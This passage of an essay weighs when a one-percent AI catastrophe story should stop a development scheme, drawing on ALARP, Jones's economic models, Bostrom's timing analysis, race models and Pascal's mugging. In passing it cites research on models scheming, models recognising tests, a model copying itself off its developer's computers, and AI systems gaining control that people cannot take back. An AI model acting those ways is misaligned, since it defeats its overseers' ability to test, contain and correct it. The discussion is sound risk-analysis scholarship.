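Engineers normally assess a risk by combining its probability with the severity of the harm. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, write that if there is even a negligible chance that an AI system causes human extinction, its severity would "appear to be infinite". They recommend the ALARP rule for AI because of this problem. In the formula, the bar falls towards zero as L grows without limit. The developer would then have to make every repair that reduces the risk from any coherent story, however much money or time it took, and would be back to something like a worst-case standard.

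They argue that ALARP eases this problem, because whoever is responsible for the risk can stop once further measures would cost grossly more than they achieve. But the rule helps only if we treat the loss as finite. The court's test compares the sacrifice with the amount of risk, which depends on severity. If the loss is infinite, so is the risk, and no sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to it. HSE guidance also quotes a judge who said that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should get.

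The rule does offer a sensible order of work. HSE asks first whether a company follows established good practice, then whether it could do anything more, and only then compares the cost with the benefit. Much of this doesn't require putting a value on human extinction. But AI has little established practice to start from, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers mostly set limits on what a model can do instead of estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.

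Expensive repairs can be justified even when the loss they would prevent is finite. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley criticise arguments that rest on the value of all future generations, because those arguments imply that people alive today should accept extreme costs to reduce the risk of extinction. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

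Suppose a $100 million repair halves a 1% risk of catastrophe. The repair is worth making if the catastrophe would cost more than $20 billion. United States agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so the repair is worth making if the catastrophe would kill more than 2,000 people. To decide, the developer doesn't need to know whether it would kill a million people or everyone.

When a repair adds risk of the same catastrophe it is meant to prevent, the size of the loss cancels out. The risky repair adds two points of risk and removes half a point whether the catastrophe would kill 2,000 people or all of humanity, so even someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad has no reason to make it.

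### What society might spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones used the same $10 million value to estimate how much society should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade.

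In his model, a person cares only about her own life and faces a single risk of extinction ten years from now. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything. Half of it can't be removed at any price, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. After allowing for ten years of ageing and discounting, the value of her remaining life is about 120 times her annual consumption.

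On these assumptions, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best share is 29.5%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, varying the starting risk between zero and 2% and the share of it that spending could remove between nothing and all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations, and it was zero in 33.1%, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When the starting risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP.

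These percentages look too high by Jones's own valuation. He calculates that people would give up at most 60% of one year's GDP to remove all the risk that spending can remove. But spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version of the model appears to measure the sacrifice in decades of income and the value of life in years. If both are measured in years and nothing else changes, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, and spending is worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about 2.4%. If people also care about one future generation, the best share is a little under 3% a year.

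But his simpler argument is sound. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to someone who values her life at $10 million, and $100,000 is more than a year's GDP per person. A program that removed the entire risk would therefore justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for two decades. The model gives a different answer because spending removes so little of the risk, so r matters as much as p.

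Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also assume that the payment removes the risk entirely. They find that even at a risk of about 1%, society would be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones and others doing similar work assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking whether it would have any reason to. If it might not, p should be lower. Jones told Gilson (2026) of Stanford that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

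### Checking a verdict built on guesses

A critic can fairly object that p, r and L are guesses, so the formula only makes a hunch look precise. Careful forecasters can easily differ tenfold about p, and nobody has measured r for most repairs. The nearest thing to a measurement of r is a result that Feakins and colleagues cite from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A training method called deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%, which would make r at least 0.9. But the reduction was measured in tests and may not carry over to real use.

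The developer only has to know whether the benefit is larger than the cost, so she can start with rough guesses and change them to see when the answer changes. The table varies the guesses this way for the 1% story.

| Change in the assumptions | Net risk removed by the cheap repair (points) | Net risk removed by the costly repair (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | −1.5 |
| The story is ten times less likely | 0.04 | −1.95 |
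| The story is ten times more likely | 4.99 | 3 |
| The answer removes all of the risk | 0.99 | −1 |
| The repair costs ten times more | 0.4 | −19.5 |
| The repair costs ten times less | 0.499 | 0.3 |
| The story is ten times less likely and the answer removes only 5% of the risk | −0.005 | −1.995 |

The minor repair is worth making even if any one of the guesses is wrong by a factor of ten. It becomes a net loss only if two guesses are wrong by that much in the same direction, and then the loss is very small. The decision not to make the major repair is more fragile, because it reverses if the story is more than four times as likely as the developer thought, or if the less careful rival is less dangerous than she feared.

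HSE applies a similar test to companies. It warns that some inputs to these calculations may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If a measure's cost exceeds the gross-disproportion limit by less than that factor, HSE doesn't regard the calculation as a compelling reason to refuse the measure. By that standard, a developer who could be wrong about p by a factor of ten hasn't yet shown that the costly repair is a mistake.

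In this situation, she should consider gathering evidence about p before she decides. Suppose her 1% estimate averages two possibilities: a 90% chance that the story's probability is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is 9.1%. A test that showed which is right would change her decision one time in ten. When it did, the costly repair would save 4.55 points at a cost of 2, a net gain of 2.55. On average the test is worth about a quarter of a point, so she should run it if it costs less than that, including any delay.

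The same test is worthless for the cheap repair, because no result could change the decision. The repair is worth making if the story's probability is above 0.02%, so it is worth making even at 0.1%. She should make the repair and save the cost of the test.

An imperfect test is worth less. If it misses half of the dangerous cases and never raises a false alarm, its value falls to about an eighth of a point. If the story is about a model that can recognise the test, she may learn almost nothing from a good result and have to choose using the estimate she already had.

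## Should a one-percent story stop a scheme?

The repair formula helps only when somebody knows of a repair. Suppose critics describe how a scheme could end with everyone dead, careful people put the probability of this at 1% if developers use the scheme on a very capable system, and months of work have produced no answer. The developer has to stop or accept the risk, and the longer she waits to stop, the more she loses by stopping.

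### Stopping early or late

A researcher loses very little by dropping a scheme that is still on paper, unless every scheme on her list has such a story. In that case, she could rank the schemes by how many unanswered stories each has and start with those that have the fewest.

A developer that refuses to train a system gives up evidence as well as a product. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to speed up once a very capable system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself, raise its capabilities slowly and use it to help with the work. Before that, they can only study weaker models.

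Training is also dangerous, though. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a powerful enough model might copy itself off its developer's computers before training has finished. Suppose a tenth of the 1% risk comes from training and internal testing. The developer then accepts a 0.1% risk to learn about the other 0.9%, which is worthwhile only if she would act on what she learns. Bostrom similarly argues that safety tests are of little use unless decision-makers let the results change their plans. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a system may find it hard not to use it, and anyone who expects this has a reason to object before training starts.

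Deployment exposes the public to the rest of the risk. It is also the stage where refusing to go ahead may achieve least, because a competitor can release a similar system soon afterwards. Most of the argument about whether a 1% failure story should be enough to stop a scheme is about the decision to deploy.

### The case for stopping

A one-percent chance that everyone dies means about 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as died in the Second World War, not counting everyone who would otherwise be born later. Nobody could learn from the mistake and try again. Christiano described a more gradual version of this problem in a 2021 podcast interview with Filan. If people hand most of their work to AI systems and then discover that the systems are pursuing other goals, the systems may already control whatever people would need to take the work back.

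Other industries tolerate only much smaller risks, even of much smaller disasters. US nuclear regulators want a reactor to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A reactor at that limit would have about a 1% chance of core damage over a century, and core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone outside the plant. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979 but released little radiation.

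Aviation has something closer to a per-story bar. The US Federal Aviation Administration expects each failure condition that could bring down an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators got this number by taking a budget of one such failure in ten million flight hours and dividing it among an assumed hundred or so failure conditions. An AI developer who divided a 1% risk budget among a hundred stories would set the bar at 0.01% per story, and a single 1% story would use up the whole budget.

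These limits are hard to apply to AI. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for a reactor or an airliner partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail, while forecasters struggle to tell a 1% failure story from a 0.1% one. Manufacturers also knew how to meet the limits. Nobody has shown that any scheme for superhuman AI carries a total risk as low as 0.01%, so a developer who adopted an aviation-style limit today couldn't build such a system. Supporters of a strict bar can reply that an industry that can't meet an ordinary safety standard shouldn't be operating.

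The people exposed to the risk haven't agreed to it, and they can't escape it as a worker might by changing jobs. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one in 1,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most a worker should face, and one in 10,000 as the most anyone should impose on the public. A one-time 1% risk of extinction gives each person about the same chance of death as a century at the public limit.

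Waiting may also produce an answer, as it did when the prover-estimator rules dealt with obfuscated arguments in debate. This is a strong reason to wait when an answer seems close, but it gets weaker with each year that researchers fail to find one.

### The next-best scheme

The main argument against letting a 1% story stop a scheme is that the developer may replace the scheme with something worse. Suppose scheme A has a total risk of 5%, including the unanswered 1% story. Scheme B has sixteen mutually exclusive stories of 0.5% each, so its total risk is 8%. If a 1% story stops a scheme, the developer has to reject A and may use B. If failure would kill all 8 billion people, using B instead of A adds 240 million expected deaths.

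A veto can also penalise well-studied schemes. Critics have had years to think of failure stories about human feedback and debate, while a scheme proposed last month may have no 1% story because nobody has looked for one. People give too little weight to failures missing from a list, so the developer should add something to B's total if B is newer.

The comparison can mislead in the other direction too, because the developer chooses what to compare. If she considers only A and B, A looks like the safe choice, and it would still look safe with a total risk of 7%. She also has to consider deploying neither and continuing with the systems she already has. If that option leaves a 2% risk from other developers, it is safer than both schemes. Christiano told Filan that this option may be hard to take. If AI does most work far more efficiently than anything else, people who want to avoid it have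 no comparable alternative and would need to cooperate to hold back.

No one can measure the totals accurately, either. If the estimate for A is 30% too low and the estimate for B is 30% too high, the true figures are about 7.1% and 6.2%, and B is the better scheme. A developer who can't rank two schemes by total risk may reasonably give extra weight to a specific failure story she knows she can't answer.

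### How much risk could the benefits justify?

A developer who stops also gives up whatever good the system would have done. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk that good could justify.

In his simple model, society runs an AI that raises consumption per person by a fraction g each year and has a probability δ of ending the world each year. Another year is worth the risk as long as

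δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at around $250,000 and average consumption at around $40,000, so v is about 6. If the AI adds 10% a year to consumption, the highest acceptable risk is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year. Society should therefore accept a year at 1% and refuse a year at 2%. But 10% is five times the usual American growth rate, and Jones says that he chose it to give AI the benefit of the doubt. If the AI adds only 5%, the limit falls to about 0.8% and society should refuse the 1% year as well.

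As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra consumption, so v rises until society should switch the AI off. How soon that happens depends on γ, which describes how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Society should then run the AI for 40 years at a risk of 1% a year, accepting a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. When γ is 2, wellbeing approaches a fixed limit however much consumption grows, and society should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 4%.

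Jones's second model is closer to the developer's decision, because it has a single risk when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

| Value of γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate | AI makes consumption unlimited |
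|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

A 1% risk is acceptable in every cell of the table. When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption adds little, because people soon get close to the maximum utility that consumption can give them. Longer lives matter much more, because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does and because they directly offset the risk of death.

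The result depends heavily on how much the future counts. With unlimited consumption and no change in the death rate, the highest acceptable risk is

1 / (1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)g₀/d),

where g₀ is growth without AI and d is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, after allowing for births and deaths. With γ at 3, v at 6, g₀ at 2% and d at 2%, this is 1/13 × 1/3, or 2.6%. If d is only 0.55%, the answer drops to 0.9%, and a 1% story becomes too risky. As d approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk. But if the AI also halves the death rate, a planner who cares a lot about the future should accept risks above 90%, since every later generation would live longer too. The same concern for future people can therefore support a very strict bar or almost no bar, depending on what AI does for medicine.

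Jones calls the annual risks he uses "completely made up", and he leaves out safety research. If research can lower the risk, it may be best to wait even when the present risk is below his cutoffs. His model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people disagree and might want stricter limits. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma model* applies diminishing value to the number of people alive. It objects that Jones's mildest assumption about risk is too bold because it corresponds to the Kelly strategy, a rule for sizing bets that stock traders consider too volatile.

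Consent is also a hard problem in this model, because people with the same beliefs about AI can disagree about whether to accept a 1% risk. When γ is 2, a person with half the average American consumption has a v of 2.5 and should accept an annual risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. A person with twice the average has a v of 13 and should refuse anything above about 0.8%.

### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People are already dying of old age and illness, and superintelligence might cure them. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately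 gives people more years on average than never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If the launch would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

Those limits don't account for how people feel about gambling with their lives. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. The limits also leave out the option of launching later, after more safety work, so he calculates the best delay. When the initial risk is 1%, launching immediately is best at almost every rate of safety progress he considers. The exception is when research removes 99% of the remaining risk per year, which makes the best delay 1.7 months.

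Bostrom's assumption about the death rate explains this result. If people have an average of 40 years left and the death rate is constant, 2.5% of them die each year. A year's delay then loses 2.5% of the population and can save at most 1%. But Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. On those figures, a one-year delay that removed the whole 1% risk would save 80 million expected lives and lose 62 million. A developer who expected a full answer within about 15 months should therefore wait, even if she cared only about people alive now. The 62 million is an upper limit, reached only if the new system would prevent every death from its first day.

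Most criticism of Bostrom concerns whose interests he counts. He calculates only what would be best for people who already exist and leaves the interests of future generations for another time. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and that humanity might have died out as a result. Another objected that counting healthy years leaves out other things existing people want, such as for their children to live or the world not to end. The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing ahead and finds that position abhorrent.

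Bostrom replied in the comments that he regards this as one part of a plausible moral view, not as the correct view. He pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. He writes in the paper that its results don't support any particular policy. So the 97% is a limit under stated assumptions, and a developer who quotes it to defend a launch is claiming more than Bostrom does.

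Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, takes nearly the opposite view of what matters, considering only whether humanity survives. The only downside of waiting is then exposure to other dangers that could end civilisation, such as engineered pandemics. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the risk from the launch by no more than the risk those other dangers pose during that year.

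Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. Humanity should then wait to launch until the AI risk is a little under 1%. A scheme with a 1% risk is almost ready, while one with a 5% risk needs about 16 more years of work. If the other dangers are a tenth as likely, the target drops to about 0.1%, and the scheme with a 1% risk needs about 22 more years. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. He also worried that people who selfishly want to survive should be willing to accept more risk.

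### If a rival goes ahead

These calculations assume that one decision-maker chooses for everyone. A developer who refuses to deploy a scheme controls only her own system, so the effect of her refusal depends on whether a rival's system would replace hers or add to the danger.

Suppose her system has a 5% risk and the rival's has an 8% risk. If the first powerful system determines what happens to everyone, only that system's risk matters, and her refusal to deploy lowers the total risk as long as the rival is less than 62.5% likely to deploy. If each system is a separate danger and the rival will deploy anyway, the total risk is 12.6% when both deploy and 8% when she refuses. Her refusal then lowers the total risk no matter how dangerous the rival's system is, unless it makes the rival more reckless.

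*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why companies might race even when they understand the danger. A catastrophe kills the winner and the losers alike, so a company that expects its rival to launch anyway faces the same disaster whether it launches or not. Only the prize then affects its decision, so in this model companies race however large the catastrophe would be.

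*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and the firms risk disaster only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. When the danger grows quickly with that gap, it is stable for both firms to slow down, meaning that neither gains by breaking away, and racing is not stable. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and slowing down are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the danger is low, they race. A single failure story with a 1% probability may be too unlikely to make firms hold back out of self-interest, in which case only an outside rule would stop them.

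It also matters who refuses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers two countries that choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The country in front is better placed to pause, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. Bostrom likewise finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any developer's lead is currently only a few months, so it would run out before researchers answered a really difficult failure story.

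*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much one company can reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. In the model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving first improves a company's chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. If they race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one company cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce their share of computing power for research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule makes all three cut their research almost to nothing, the risk falls to 6%.

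Refusing alone therefore achieves about a quarter of what the common rule does. Most of that comes from removing one dangerous system. If the other two companies carried on as before, the risk would fall to about 61%. The remaining four percentage points come from the rivals slowing down, which they may not always do. For small changes in speed, they slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value each company has without winning it, where N is the number of companies. That multiple is 3 for three companies and 8 for four, so in a crowded industry with a modest prize, one company's restraint can make the others go faster.

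Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and doesn't present it as an estimate. When he starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. The companies in his model also choose one fixed research level, and when one slows down, the others don't gain its engineers or computing power. In reality they might, and slowing down would then achieve less than the model predicts.

### Obligations short of a veto

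Some proposals would make the developer act on a 1% story without forcing her to abandon the scheme. The lightest requirement is a written response, in which she would record how likely she thinks the story is, the total risk of the scheme, what she would use instead, and which of her staff disagree. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a possible US government project to build artificial general intelligence, recommends a formal channel for dissent that has to settle each complaint as well as record it. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends that a separate team estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint, so that the people managing the risk aren't the only ones measuring it.

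A written response takes little effort, but a company could write a careful reply to every story and never change a plan. Bostrom warns that badly designed rules can produce "safety theater", in which paperwork replaces work on the risk itself.

A stronger duty is to gather more evidence before deploying. Bostrom models this as a policy of launching soon if a system keeps passing safety tests and waiting if it keeps failing. In his model, the chance of failing a test equals the system's risk of catastrophe, so a system with a 1% risk passes 99% of the time and one with a 10% risk passes 90%. If the risk stays the same, ten passes in a row favour the safer system by only 2.6 to 1, and it takes 32 to reach 20 to 1. Bostrom says that such tests are better at picking out a clearly terrible system than at separating a 10% risk from a 20% one. The developer could learn from them that her 1% estimate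 was far too low, but she could hardly confirm it.

The developer could also limit what she deploys, for example to a research agent that works offline. Suppose this limited deployment has a total risk of 0.5%, compared with 5% for a full release. She keeps some of the benefit and gets more time to look for an answer. But a rival who releases everything still gets most of the customers, so this works best if she has a lead or her competitors have promised to do the same.

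Bostrom points out that if a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may be less willing to pause later, when it would be useful. A developer who halts over every failure story with a 1% chance of coming true may likewise find that nobody listens when she reports one with a 20% chance.

Hastings-Woodhouse would set two levels in advance, one at which staff must report a dangerous capability and a much higher one at which work must stop. She would also give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model. If the same rules applied to failure stories, a 1% story could trigger a report, tests and limits on use, while the board decided whether the scheme's total risk was high enough to stop it. The developer would have to agree to the stopping level before knowing which scheme it would rule out.

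## Is any story too unlikely to matter, whatever the stakes?

The cost formula sets no minimum probability. Suppose a failure would kill all 8 billion people, and preventing one death is worth $10 million. A developer should pay up to $80 million to remove a story with a one-in-a-billion chance of coming true, and up to $80,000 to remove a one-in-a-trillion story. If she also counts everyone who might live later, these spending limits disappear. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis (2023) notes that a 10^-20 chance of 10^40 units of value has the same expected value as a certain 10^20 units, but that few people would treat the two as equal when making a decision.

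The developer could avoid this by setting a floor, a probability below which she ignores a story whatever the stakes. Writers have proposed such floors since the 18th century, and most of the modern argument starts from a thought experiment about a robbery.

### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it sensible to believe in God. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging* replaces the infinite reward with a finite threat. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are shorthand for enormous numbers. Even 3↑↑↑3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes, and the mugger's number is far larger.

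Yudkowsky showed that under Solomonoff induction, one standard way of assigning probabilities, a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. This method halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. Suppose the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits with 3↑↑3 victims, and another arrow adds ten more bits. The extra arrow divides the probability by 1,024, to about 10^-304. But it also replaces 7.6 trillion victims with a number that has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. Expected deaths therefore rise as the claim gets wilder, so anyone who strictly maximizes expected value pays the mugger.

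Several readers objected that paying might just as easily cause the deaths, so the two possibilities cancel. Yudkowsky had already replied that they would have to cancel exactly, because even a tiny difference in their probabilities gets multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3. He had no solution that satisfied him, and he worried that an AI built to calculate expected value would lack the instinct that leads a person to laugh the mugger off.

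*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to pay Pascal back tomorrow with interest. Pascal gives him a 1-in-1,000 chance of returning ten times the money, but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times, since he doubts the man has that much. The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer's expected value is 10^18 × 10^-16 = 100 happy days, 99 more than the wallet's, so Pascal hands it over.

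Pascal loses because he assigns the same probability to every possible promise before he hears one. If his belief had kept falling in proportion to the size of the promise, as it did when the promises were of money, no promise could have persuaded him.

A critic with a failure story can't exaggerate the stakes as much as the mugger can, because she can't threaten more people than exist. At a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, the developer should therefore pay at most $8. The problem returns if the developer also counts future people. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future, and its mugger asks only for a pint of beer. Everyday actions have an infinitesimal chance of changing what happens to humanity, and with enough future lives at stake, that chance can outweigh the price of the pint.

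### Arguments for a floor

In risk regulation, the de minimis principle lets a decision-maker ignore a risk that is small enough, or at least treat it very differently from other risks. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, report that some supporters put the line at one in 10,000 and others at one in a million. One supporter, Peterson, thinks nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. He concedes that any exact figure is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why we should ignore a one-in-a-million risk but not one that is 0.001% larger, so he prefers a vague limit. The principle is attractive in practice because regulators have limited time and could spend all of it on trivial risks.

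The French naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000 as the cutoff in 1777. A healthy man of 56 had about that chance of dying within the next day, and Buffon observed that such men give it no thought. But a man who faces that risk every day has a 3.6% chance of dying within the year, which is high enough to be a good reason to write a will. A one in 10,000 chance that everyone dies at once means 800,000 expected deaths.

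Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, because otherwise they will probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Besides Pascal's mugging, he relies on the St. Petersburg game, in which a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the game's expected value, which therefore exceeds any entry fee. But someone who pays $1 million to play gets her money back only if the first 19 tosses all land tails, which happens about once in 524,000 games.

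With Buffon's floor, she would count only the outcomes in which the game ends within 13 tosses, and pay at most $13. This solves the problem with the game, but the method has a weakness. Each outcome she ignores has a probability below one in 10,000, but together they have a probability of one in 8,192. They fall below the floor only if she counts them separately, as with the story that a critic splits among ten culprits.

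Monton also argues that maximising expected value works well over a very long series of gambles, but people don't live long enough to play one. Someone who takes a one-in-a-million gamble every day for 80 years has only a 3% chance of ever winning. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, finds this fairly persuasive for choices about one's own life, but less so in ethics, where a great many people make such choices and some of their gambles will succeed. His reply is weaker for a developer who faces a single story once than for an industry that trains many systems.

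### What a floor would ignore

Lundgren and Stefánsson's main objection to ignoring small risks is that they add up. Suppose a new chemical gives each of 10 million people a one-in-a-million chance of death, and they live in 10,000 towns that each decide whether to allow it. If risks of one in a million or less can be ignored, every town can allow the chemical. About ten people would then die, and the chance that nobody dies is about one in 22,000. The rule can't be right, because it treats a nearly certain death as negligible.

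The regulator could instead apply the floor to the whole population over time. But she would then have to predict what other chemicals people will introduce and how long they will use them, which nobody can do. The principle is meant to save effort, and applied this way it would not save any.

Even with a floor as low as one in a million, failure stories add up, as the forty small ones did. If the industry trains 1,000 dangerous systems a year and each has 100 independent stories with a probability of about one in a million, the floor would let developers ignore every story, but the chance of catastrophe would be 9.5% a year.

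Lundgren and Stefánsson also compare two playground paints that are identical except that one contains a chemical that slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the risk is below the floor, someone who applies the principle strictly has to call the paints equally good, although one is plainly safer. Barrington (2022) adds in *Deontological decision theory* that a person who excludes unlikely outcomes stops caring how unlikely or how bad those outcomes are. With a floor of one in a million, she is indifferent between a one-in-two-million catastrophe and a one-in-a-trillion one.

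A developer can avoid the problem with the paints by treating the floor as a limit on effort. She would ignore a story below it only if answering the story took extra effort, and would still choose the safer of two designs that took the same effort. She would also have to estimate the total probability of the stories she sets aside, because small risks can still add up under this version of the floor. Aven and Seif think the de minimis principle is worth keeping despite its faults, as a useful perspective for handling risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren respond to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022).

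### The price of refusing long odds

Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the view that any chance of a gain, however tiny, is better than a certain modest gain if the possible gain is large enough. He admits that this seems absurd, but he thinks people's feelings about small probabilities are a poor guide. In studies he cites, many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and some wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

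One of his arguments, taken from Nicholas Beckstead, is a chain of comparisons. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better than saving one life for certain. Cutting the probability by another 0.0001% seems worthwhile if the number of lives rises enormously again. After about 21 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is one in a billion, yet each option seemed better than the one before. Anyone who wants a floor has to reject at least one of these steps. With a floor of one in a million, a developer would work harder to prevent a 1.01-in-a-million chance of one death than a 0.99-in-a-million chance of everyone's death.

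Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, conclude that everyone has to accept one of three problems: being reckless and taking every trade in the chain, being timid and refusing some trade that seems excellent, or denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas also work out versions for bad outcomes, which are the ones that concern a developer.

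Someone could try to do without a floor by capping how bad an outcome can be. Suppose she counts no disaster as worse than a million deaths. She would accept one certain death to avoid a 10% chance of 20 deaths, since the gamble kills two people on average. If both death tolls were a million times larger, the cap would make 20 million deaths count as one million. She would then count the gamble as only 100,000 expected deaths and prefer it to a million certain deaths. Wilkinson objects that changing the scale shouldn't reverse her choice.

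His last argument uses ancient history. Suppose a woman would rather save one life for certain than take a 1% chance of saving any number, however large. She cares about the total good in all of history, but doesn't know how well life went in ancient Egypt. Her uncertainty is very wide, with a 50% chance that the truth lies within 100 lives of her best guess and a long tail of extreme possibilities on both sides.

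If the target for the total is her best guess, saving one life makes the difference only if history falls short by less than one life, which has a probability of about 0.3%. The gamble makes the difference if history falls short by any amount and the gamble succeeds, which has a probability of 0.5%. If the prize is large enough, the gamble gives her a better chance of reaching every possible target, so she should take it, on a principle so weak that hardly anyone rejects it. But if she studied the past and learned the true total, she would refuse the gamble again, whatever the total was. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

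Other philosophers are unconvinced by fanaticism. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* lists several arguments against it, including that fanatics are vulnerable to money pumps, which are series of trades that each look attractive but together leave them worse off. A reader's *Summary* of a paper by Christian Tarsney reports a middle position, in which someone may have no preference either way about extreme gambles.

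A developer can avoid most of this dispute if she counts only people alive now. Wilkinson's arguments require a prize that can grow without limit, but the most she can lose is 8 billion lives. The formula then gives her a small but sensible amount to spend on each story, and she doesn't need a separate probability floor to protect her from the mugger.

### Where ordinary risks fall

Lewis argues that people call small probabilities Pascalian far too readily. Airlines spend heavily on making engines reliable and still prepare for an engine failure. People routinely reduce or insure against risks between one in 1,000 and one in a million, and we call this prudence. Lewis thinks 1% is definitely not Pascalian and one in 10 billion can reasonably be called Pascalian, and he suggests one in a million as a very conservative threshold. The Effective Altruism Forum article *Pascal's mugging* also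 warns that people sometimes apply the term to any high-stakes case, whatever its probability.

| Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | Far above Lewis's threshold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | Buffon's floor |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | Lewis's threshold |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | Reasonably Pascalian, according to Lewis |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | 0.0000008 | Pascal's trust in the mugger |

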